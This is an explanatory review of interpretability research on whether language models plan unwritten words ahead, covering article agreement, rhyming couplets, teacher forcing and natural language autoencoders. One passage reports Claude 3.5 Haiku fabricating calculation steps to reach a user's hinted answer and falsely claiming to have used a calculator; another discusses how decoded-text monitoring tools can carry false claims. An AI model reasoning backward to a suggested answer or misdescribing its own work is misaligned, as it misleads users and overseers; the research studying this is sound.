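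Each network in the path task also had two correct routes and one decoy. The prompt's code was about 6 to 8 times as informative about the correct route the model did not take as about the decoy for short paths, but less than twice as informative for longer ones. The models therefore seem to have kept some information about alternatives they didn't write.

Like probe results, these values don't show that the model uses the information. The prompt contains the whole network, so a good summary of it contains some information about every point on the route. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat the measure as a direct test of planning. They also scaled the values separately for each task, so only the pattern over successive tokens can be compared across tasks.

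Models trained to predict several future tokens at once showed no consistent difference in the planning measures when given the same tests. On the longer paths, however, they answered correctly 85% of the time, against 60% for models with ordinary training. A random choice among the three routes would be correct two times in three, so the ordinary models' 60% is no evidence that they had learned to look ahead.

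### When training supplies the previous word

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can remove the pressure to plan. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens instead of its own, a method called teacher forcing. Those tokens can make the rest of an answer so easy to predict that the model never learns how to begin it.

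They demonstrate this with a star-shaped network, in which several separate paths lead out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one path), and has to write the path between them. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead, but an easy method is to trace the only route back from the goal to the centre and then write it in reverse.

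Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can look up the only connection leading outwards. It can do the same at every later step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, the losses at the later steps fall almost to zero, and so do their off-diagonal gradients, which could have trained the model to work out the path in advance.

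The cheat doesn't work for the first step. To get that step right, the model has to combine several operations, and training doesn't reward a partly correct combination. With ten candidate operations at each of five stages, there are 100,000 combinations, and perhaps only one gives the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of stages.

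In their experiments, the models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better on new ones than choosing a path at random, with about 50% accuracy for two paths and 20% for five. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, so the architecture was probably not the cause. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. Training them to write the path backwards solved the problem. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also worked, but only on some of the easier path networks.

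Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may choose a backstory because it will resolve a conflict, but a model in training sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution. It could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to set them up. Their conjecture would be hard to test.

Later work suggests that the star task is an extreme case. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also found that next-token training stayed at 50% on two-path stars. The researchers then tried binary trees, where the correct path keeps branching and seeing one step doesn't reveal the next. Without the cheat, next-token training began to learn the task, although training on several tokens at once still worked better. Ordinary text is probably closer to the trees in this respect, since one word seldom determines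 the next.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, got next-token models to solve the star task itself. They scored the models on the list of connections as well as the answer, which is closer to how developers train language models on whole documents. Models scored only on the answer needed far more examples. Even when models were scored on both, the number of examples needed rose steeply with the size of the star, and the researchers stopped runs that reached 50 million. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, needed far fewer examples and learned to start from the goal. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to look ahead on this task, but very inefficiently.

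Changing what the model has to predict can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that also learned to predict their own next hidden state solved every version of the star task in the study. Three methods that add predictions of other tokens failed on some versions and made the models worse at predicting the next token.

### Would reinforcement learning restore the pressure?

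Hanna and Ameisen apply the teacher-forcing argument to "an accountant". If a model gives "an" a probability of 20% when a better model would give it 90%, its loss at that position is about 1.5 higher. The training text then supplies "an", so the model can still predict "accountant". When the model writes its own text, a wrong "a" stays in the sentence, and the model has to continue from it.

They suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning may therefore create more pressure to plan. Here, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward answers more likely. An early word that leads to a bad ending can then become less likely because of that ending. This can't happen under teacher forcing, because the model's own word choices never affect the text that follows.

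Hanna and Ameisen found some indirect evidence by comparing Qwen3 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an" over "a". The instruction-tuned models were much better at sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the verb depends on a number that comes after it. The base models could do the subtraction but still tended to write "are". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training material, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

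Nainani and colleagues cite a study of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Another study found representations of planned box movements in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Both networks learned by reinforcement learning, but neither is a language model, and looking ahead may help in chess under any kind of training.

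Reinforcement learning usually lets a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, so a model under pressure to plan could put the plan in the text. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) gives this as a reason for using next-token training in its tests of hidden planning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses such written planning in path-finding, where the model produces the route one point at a time. To test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion, researchers would have to train the same base model with next-token prediction and with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, allow no written working, and compare how strongly its representations of later words affect the words before them.

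## Does a model choose "a" or "an" from the noun it has not yet written?

A 2023 blog post, *We found an neuron in GPT 2*, examined how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has written the next word. Given a prompt about picking an apple, the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the researchers replaced the apple with a lemon, "a" became more likely than "an". They then copied the value of a single neuron, one of the numbers computed inside layer 31, from the apple run into the lemon run. This restored half of the original gap between the scores for "an" and "a".

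The neuron mostly raises the score for "an", which explains how the model produces the word but not how it detects that a vowel is coming. The prompt also contained the word "apple", so the model didn't have to come up with the noun. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Some shortfall is normal, because a rarer word can be fairly likely in many places without being the most likely. But later experiments also found a strong default to "a".

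### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the missing step in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They built three sets of sentences that strongly suggest a particular word but first require the model to write a shorter word that agrees with it.

| Task | Example | Agreeing word | Later word | Size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 353 with "a", 105 with "an" |
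| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (The sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | 223 with "el", 188 with "la" |

In the a/an and el/la tasks, they put a completed sentence about another noun before each example, because without it the models often continued with something other than an article. They then measured recall, which for "an" is the share of sentences needing "an" in which the model gave "an" the highest probability of any next token.

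Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, though the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did so by always choosing "a". The share of "an" cases that models got right rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% in the 14B model. Slightly smaller models could do the verb task. All the models could produce "are", but the two smallest failed on "is" and the 4B model scored just below chance. Models with 8 billion or more parameters made no mistakes on this task.

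The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Either these models worked out the number only after the verb, or they worked it out earlier but it had too little effect on their choice of verb.

### From "accountant" to "an"

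In the 14B model, the circuit for the accountant sentence runs through features at the position of "is". The job description activates features for accountants and accounting. These activate features that promote "acc", the start of the noun, and the noun features then activate features that promote the article, giving "an" a high probability. This happens in one forward pass, with "accountant" as an unwritten intermediate result, much like Texas in the Dallas example.

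The accountant features don't seem to be specific to planning, since they also respond to ordinary mentions of accountants. To test the effect of such features across the whole set, Hanna and Ameisen needed a rule that software could apply. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either it promoted the expected noun (or the noun's beginning) or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

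They then measured how much of the input's influence on the output passed through these features. The share was small, probably because much of the circuit only establishes that some article comes next. In sentences that needed "an", the share was larger when the model got the article right than when it got it wrong. In sentences that needed "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

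For a more direct test, the researchers changed the models' planning features. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set them to zero, and the probability of "an" fell in the sentences that needed it. Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied them by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Setting those to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

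Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the models writing "a" by default. It is far more common than "an", so a model can write it without using the noun. If the experimenter removes "therapist", the model still writes "a", but if the experimenter removes "accountant", nothing overrides the default. The models had about as many planning features active for nouns that take "a" as for nouns that take "an". They therefore seem to anticipate both kinds of noun, but only nouns that take "an" make much difference to the article. By the two-part definition, "an accountant" involves backward planning and "a therapist" may not.

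The same features help explain why the mid-sized models were unreliable. When the 4B and 8B models failed on "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. The smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14B model had many whether it succeeded or failed. The mid-sized models seem to have a working connection from the noun to the article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough.

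These interventions measured only the article, so they don't show whether the same features cause the model to write the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested that separately by boosting planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often went on to write the noun.

### Could something simpler explain the result?

The accountant feature might directly make "an" more likely. If its output pointed towards "an" as well as "accountant", a general boost to both articles would be enough for the model to choose the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their usual values, which left only the direct route. Setting the planning features to zero then did less damage, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, as the circuit suggests.

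In the test on children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is also evidence against a direct boost, and it suggests that the noun influences the article only where the sentence already needs one.

The direct route matters more in Chinese, where a measure word comes between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases at the low end of the size range and 52% at the high end. The direct route alone produced about half of this effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

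The model may instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored unit. This example supports their general claim, but it doesn't rule out stored units in the a/an task.

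Invented words are a better test, because a model can't have stored a phrase containing a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran this test on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first trained a classifier on token embeddings, the vectors that enter the bottom of the network, to tell words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound. The training words, such as "apple" and "banana", had spellings that match their sound. Across the three models, the classifier still got 129 of 132 exceptions such as "hour" and "university" right. A single direction in the embeddings was enough to separate the two groups.

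Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial table entries for each model, each standing for an invented word. The entries were statistically similar to those of real words, and only the part that encodes the first sound varied. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with the invented word in the gap. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an". The models almost always chose "a" when the first-sound part had a typical consonant value, and mostly chose "an" when it had a typical vowel value. They had evidently learned something that works like a rule, not just a list of phrases. But the invented word was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to anticipate it.

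Kim and Lee used Wikipedia passages to test nouns that the model has to anticipate. They trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the top-layer hidden state at the article, which the model uses to predict the next word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time, far more often than at random positions. They then used the map in reverse to find a direction for the coming word's first sound, and moved the hidden state along it. At the best layers, this switched the article between "a" and "an" in 84 to 90% of cases. The figure was 86% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

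The flips are weaker evidence of planning than they look. The map could learn that a hidden state about to produce "an" usually precedes a word that starts with a vowel sound. The direction taken from the map may then partly represent "an" itself, and moving along it would change the article without involving any noun. In all the English models, the flips happened only in late layers, close to the output, and in the 70B model they appeared at a later layer than the forecast of the noun.

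These results are compatible with the smallest Qwen3 models never choosing "an", because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct. Their experiment therefore examines what happens when a small model gets "an" right, not how often it does. They also used other models, and the size at which this ability appears may vary between families.

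### Where the noun's gender decides

The models did much worse on the Spanish task. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never passed 60%, and even "el" was not always right. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. The ones Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender and so can't help the model choose between "el" and "la".

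They suspect the cause is Qwen3's limited ability in languages other than English and Chinese. Kim and Lee had more success with models built for French and Italian. Their steering flipped the article in 75% of French cases and 66% of Italian ones. This fits the suspicion, but the tasks differ because the choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in French and between "un" and "uno" in Italian depend on sound, not gender. None of these experiments shows a model using a planned noun's gender to choose the article.

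### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". Each prompt began with two questions and their answers ("a bicycle" and "an airplane") to show the model the answer format. They steered from "eye" to "heart" using the same method as for rhymes, except that they averaged over 13 questions about each noun and intervened at one token near the end of a new question.

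Steering made the target noun more frequent, and the articles shifted to match in all 23 models. For example, when the researchers steered a question about an eye towards "heart", "an" became less common and "a" more common. The target noun still appeared far less often than in answers to questions about it. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where either noun in the pair would do.

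The researchers tried intervening at the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and used whichever worked best, usually the last word. The question mark was best for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, and for one Qwen model on questions that pointed to a particular noun. The position matters because an average over questions about hearts probably captures what those questions ask as well as their answer, so the intervention may have changed how the model interpreted the question before it had reached any answer. Either way, the article followed the new noun, but the experiment can't show that the model normally settles on a noun by the end of the question.

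Maar and colleagues also tried the verb task on Gemma 3 27B, using questions whose answer was either 1 or 3, such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering the model towards 1 at the question mark made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have carried information about the number as well as changing the verb.

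But the effect was rare. Steering produced "is" in 9% of cases across all the test questions whose answer was 3. With ten such questions, the one about keys would account for almost all of those cases. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3, as one would expect if steering affected only the verb.

### How far ahead the model looks

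The interventions on "an" in Qwen3 are the best evidence that an unwritten noun can change the word before it. They test the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows, since the noun immediately follows the article. The description also leaves little choice of noun, so the model has to retrieve a suitable word but not choose between several good ones. It doesn't have to retain that noun either, because after writing "an" it can work out "accountant" again from the description and the article.

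Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan in one situation at a time, instead of developing a general planning mechanism that they apply to every task. Models would start with situations that are common and make the most difference to the training loss. Article agreement is an obvious candidate, because English text requires it constantly.

A word already in the text can also keep a model from writing the word it anticipated. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30 to 40% of the time. In the verb task, the 14B and 32B models tended to write "1" if the text already contained "is", however many animals were left.

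## Does Claude choose an ending before it writes the words that lead to it?

A rhyme leaves more room for planning than "an accountant" does, because the model usually has several rhyming words to choose from and writes most of the line before the rhyme. In the experiment that made planning in language models widely known, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

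The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. The researchers expected the model to improvise the rhyme. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, they had set out to show that the model didn't plan. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the unexpected result to general readers.

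### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoder whose features can contribute directly to several layers. Theirs had 30 million features. They started from the token "rabbit" and traced back which features had made it probable. If the model had improvised, two paths should have met at the end of the line, one for the rhyme and one for the sense. But an important part of the circuit ran through the line break before the second line:

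1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

The model therefore had two candidate endings at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Features for planned words, like the accountant features in Qwen3, don't seem to be specific to planning. The "green" feature that the researchers found in another poem also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, even when it's misspelled.

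### Changing the planned word

To check the circuit, the researchers changed these features in the model. They first kept the words of the second line fixed and measured only the probability of the last token. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature at one token at a time. The predicted last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Since the words in between were fixed, the change must have reached the end of the line through attention.

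Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features at other tokens removed little, because those features were active only at the line break. Adding the "green" feature could have worked at any token, so its failure at the others is more informative. If the feature simply made "green" the next word, adding it should have worked best just before the rhyme.

Besides forward planning, the researchers studied backward planning by tracing what led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a", which helped produce the comparison that "rabbit" completes. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

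They then had the model write the whole line again 500 times for each intervention. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a sensible line ending in "habit". With "green" added, the line still made sense but ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. If the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, the line should still have rhymed.

It is less clear whether the model had *chosen* "rabbit" at the line break. If random sampling leads some lines to "rabbit" and others to "habit", the hidden state at the line break is still the same in every run, so it can't record which ending a particular line will get. It can represent both endings, one more strongly than the other, and the words sampled along the way may determine which one appears. Greedy decoding can make the stronger candidate at the line break look like a final decision.

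### Twenty-five poems

To test whether the model would also write towards a planned word in poems other than the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or "green" feature before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem that began with moonlight continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Some of the successes are less impressive. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", though nothing earlier in the line leads to "green". The 70% figure is based only on endings, so it doesn't measure how often the model built a line that suited the new word. One of the lines shown as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.

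The researchers also supplied the plan themselves in this test. It shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can often write a line that leads to a word represented at the line break, but not how often the model puts such a representation there unaided. When the researchers looked for planned words the model had produced itself, they found them in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model wasn't planning.

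### How much weight the poems can bear

Jacopin points out that the test of different positions used a single poem and that the researchers didn't report how strongly they steered. They also chose the features by hand, and that choice can greatly affect the result. In one of Jacopin's own set-ups, with a small open model, replacing the injected feature with another changed the effect from about 3.5-fold to nearly 34,000-fold. Anthropic has released neither Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights nor the transcoder, so outsiders can't repeat the full experiment. Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results.

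The graph holds attention fixed, so it also can't explain why the end of the line attended to the line break. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours. Lindsey and colleagues say they selected successful cases, and they present them as examples of what can happen in a model.

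The carrot result is still unlikely to be an accident. The intervention worked where the graph indicated it would and nowhere else. The suppression test is the most convincing evidence because it removed something the model had computed itself, and the model switched to the other candidate in the graph. There is much less evidence about how often Claude plans its rhymes.

### Working backwards from a given answer

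The same paper describes a case in which the user supplied the ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to solve a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't compute that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4.

The model wrote out its steps as if it were calculating, and gave a cosine value beginning with 0.8. In the graph, this value came from the hint. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the "8" in 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

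For every hint tested, the model produced steps that ended at the answer the user suggested. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it always found the right root and kept to the right answer, despite some second-guessing. When the problem used the hard cosine and gave no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

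The hint experiment is good evidence that a later goal can shape an earlier step. It is weaker evidence about unwritten plans, because the goal was in the transcript from the start, so the model never had to come up with it or keep it hidden. Nainani and colleagues would put it in their "can't say" class for that reason. Claude also had to account for the multiplication by 5 that came next, but the problem and its own text had already mentioned the 5.

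The example was artificial, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, but it does show that written steps can hide the direction of the reasoning. The model worked backward from the answer to get the cosine, but a reader would think it had used the cosine to get the answer.

### Turning the line break into text

In 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet with a different method and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the hidden state.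 Training rewards the pair for a small error:

error = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

There are no correct descriptions to train the verbalizer on, because nobody knows what a hidden state means. The idea is that if another model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the state from the verbalizer's text, the text must contain much of the same information. The researchers measure how well this works by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average hidden state and 1 if it makes no errors. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

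At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer described a comic poem about a rabbit that takes a carrot. It suggested several continuations, such as "He was a hungry rabbit", and also mentioned "habit". It gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, but the actual words were "grab it". The verbalizer may have detected the planned word and reported it as already written, or it may have garbled "grab it", which has nearly the same letters.

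Other details in the decoded text were invented. It quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this quotation as an example of a hallucination.

The verbalizer's mention of a rabbit is weak evidence of a plan. If the hidden state contained only the information that someone in a comic poem had grabbed a carrot, the verbalizer could still infer a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which Pochinkov and colleagues also conceded for powerful decoders.

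### Editing the text to change the rhyme

The researchers therefore tested whether the decoded text could be used to change the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a vector Δ, which they added to the model's hidden state at the line break, in one layer:

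h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength, α, was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". Its most common endings were then "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Even at the strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some lines were partly incoherent. One described the hunger as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The new words evidently affected what the model wrote, but they didn't always give it a coherent plan for a line.

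This steering affected a word further ahead than Jacopin's did in small models, where the injected word nearly always opened the line. But it is less specific than the earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The edit removed "rabbit" and added "mouse" in one step, so it can't show what the model would have done if only "rabbit" had been removed. Changing "carrots" to "cheese" may also have changed the model's representation of the poem's subject, and a poem about cheese could lead to "mouse" without any change to a planned rhyme.

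Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the vector may promote "mouse" simply because the edited text contains the word. They point to another experiment, in which the user asked for an odd number but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't tell it to. That suggests the method can change more than word frequencies, but the behaviour was fragile and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

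A stricter test gave different results for the two models. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding a vector to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently ended the line with "mouse" when they did this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding without relying on the transcoder. The replacement didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour at all. The plan in Opus may lie mainly in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt state may have been too inaccurate. The evidence for a plan at the line break is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

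### How far to trust decoded text

Researchers can check a verbalizer's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model is planning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that came up at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and repeated claims, then confirming them by another method.

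The training method helps explain the errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify a hidden state, which a false description can also do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by matching each decoded text to a hidden state from a set of 40. The match was correct 95.0% of the time with the original texts and 94.9% after the researchers falsified one claim in each. The false claim barely affected the reconstruction, so training would have done almost nothing to correct it.

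*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Verbalizers normally start by learning from another model's descriptions of texts. The researchers replaced these with descriptions meant to be false. After training, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one with a normal start. Fewer than 1% of its claims were plausible, but even with the normal start only 7.6% were, so this autoencoder was far worse than the one for Opus 4.6. One reason the reconstruction stayed nearly as good is probably that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the closing paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, contributes most to the reconstruction.

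More training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three families of open models, the texts became more useful for predicting what a model would do but also contained more unsupported details. Training on the range of hidden states that a text might describe, instead of a single one, limited these details.

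In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made decoded texts substantially more accurate by adding a reward for true claims near the end of training on Qwen3-8B. When they used the reward throughout training, the texts became vague. They also found good evidence that decoded text contains real information, because Qwen3-8B was nearly always better at identifying a writer's native language or a book's period from decoded text than from the passage itself.

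Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any working, and checked whether the decoded text named a plausible method of solution. It did so more often early in training than later, even though the reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may drop information about the model's reasoning when other details do more to reduce the reconstruction error. It could leave out a planned rhyme for the same reason, so the model may have a plan that the decoded text doesn't mention.

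## Do open models plan their rhymes too?

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can run similar rhyme experiments on open models. Four teams and one researcher working alone have published results since August 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues found a model that improvises the couplet Claude had planned, and they conclude that planning isn't universal. The other results fall in between. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which token the researchers changed and what they counted as success.

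### One model, two strategies

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes and makes some sense, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had planned it. The researchers applied their two criteria at each word of the line, and no feature met both. They then examined the circuit behind "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to speech sounds, and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The model seems to have combined the sound with the idea of a compulsion near the end of the line.

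The test could have missed a plan. A feature qualifies only if it promotes the later token itself, so a feature for the sound of the rhyme would not qualify even if it shaped the whole line. The result also comes from a single couplet.

The same model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. In the sorting program described earlier, a feature for a later "1" led the model to write a comma. The researchers traced such features back to the word "sorted", three tokens before the comma and eleven before the "1". At that word, the features appeared in the lowest layer, where the model has done little more than process individual words, so this earliest trace may reflect the request to sort by the second item more than a plan for the code.

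Another task is to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model's solution starts by sorting the list with "digits.sort()", and a feature that promotes "sort" is active before the model writes "digits". Suppressing this feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead, and it never sorted the list and failed the tests. This resembles the choice of "an" before "accountant", because "digits" is a good first word only if "sort" is coming.

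Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model on the 24 tasks they had classified as planned or improvised by the tuned model. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. For the tetrahedral formula, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign feature, the model gave the right formula. They infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the planned tasks may just have been harder. The researchers found no rule that predicted when the tuned model would plan, and it sometimes switched strategy from one token to the next.

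### Removing the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each group. They used 85 of each group's lines to compute the steering vectors and the other 20 to test them, generating a second line 50 times for each test prompt.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the steered model produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. The rate was substantially lower only in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that rhymed badly even without steering.

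Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. One test couplet began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered the model from "-ick" towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" lead naturally to "rain", so the new rhyme affected the line two words before it appeared.

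To measure this across many couplets, Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test, in which they delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model supply the missing word. All 23 models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, estimated from how often they supplied words from the other rhyme groups. Lines written under steering also led to the target rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own.

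A model can pass this test without planning far ahead, since the researchers remove only one word. If it chooses the phrase "in the night" when it reaches "in", then "night" is easy to recover from "in the". The poem's subject could also help. If the first line ends in "night", both lines are more likely to be about darkness, which makes "night" a good ending whether or not it rhymes.

Steering reduces this second problem because the first line comes from a different rhyme group. But the vector for "-ight" averages over lines that end in words such as "night", "light" and "bright", so it may encode some of their meaning as well as their sound.

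Maar and colleagues also compared the next-word probabilities at every token with and without steering. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most probable next word right after the opening "Now", although the probabilities as a whole hadn't shifted much. So the rhyme can slightly influence the line early on, even if most of its effect comes later.

### How Qwen finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen3. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete them. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

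They then drew circuits for successful couplets. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of the rhyme when it began the second line. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound were active. Similar sound features then became active in the second line and eventually led to "laid".

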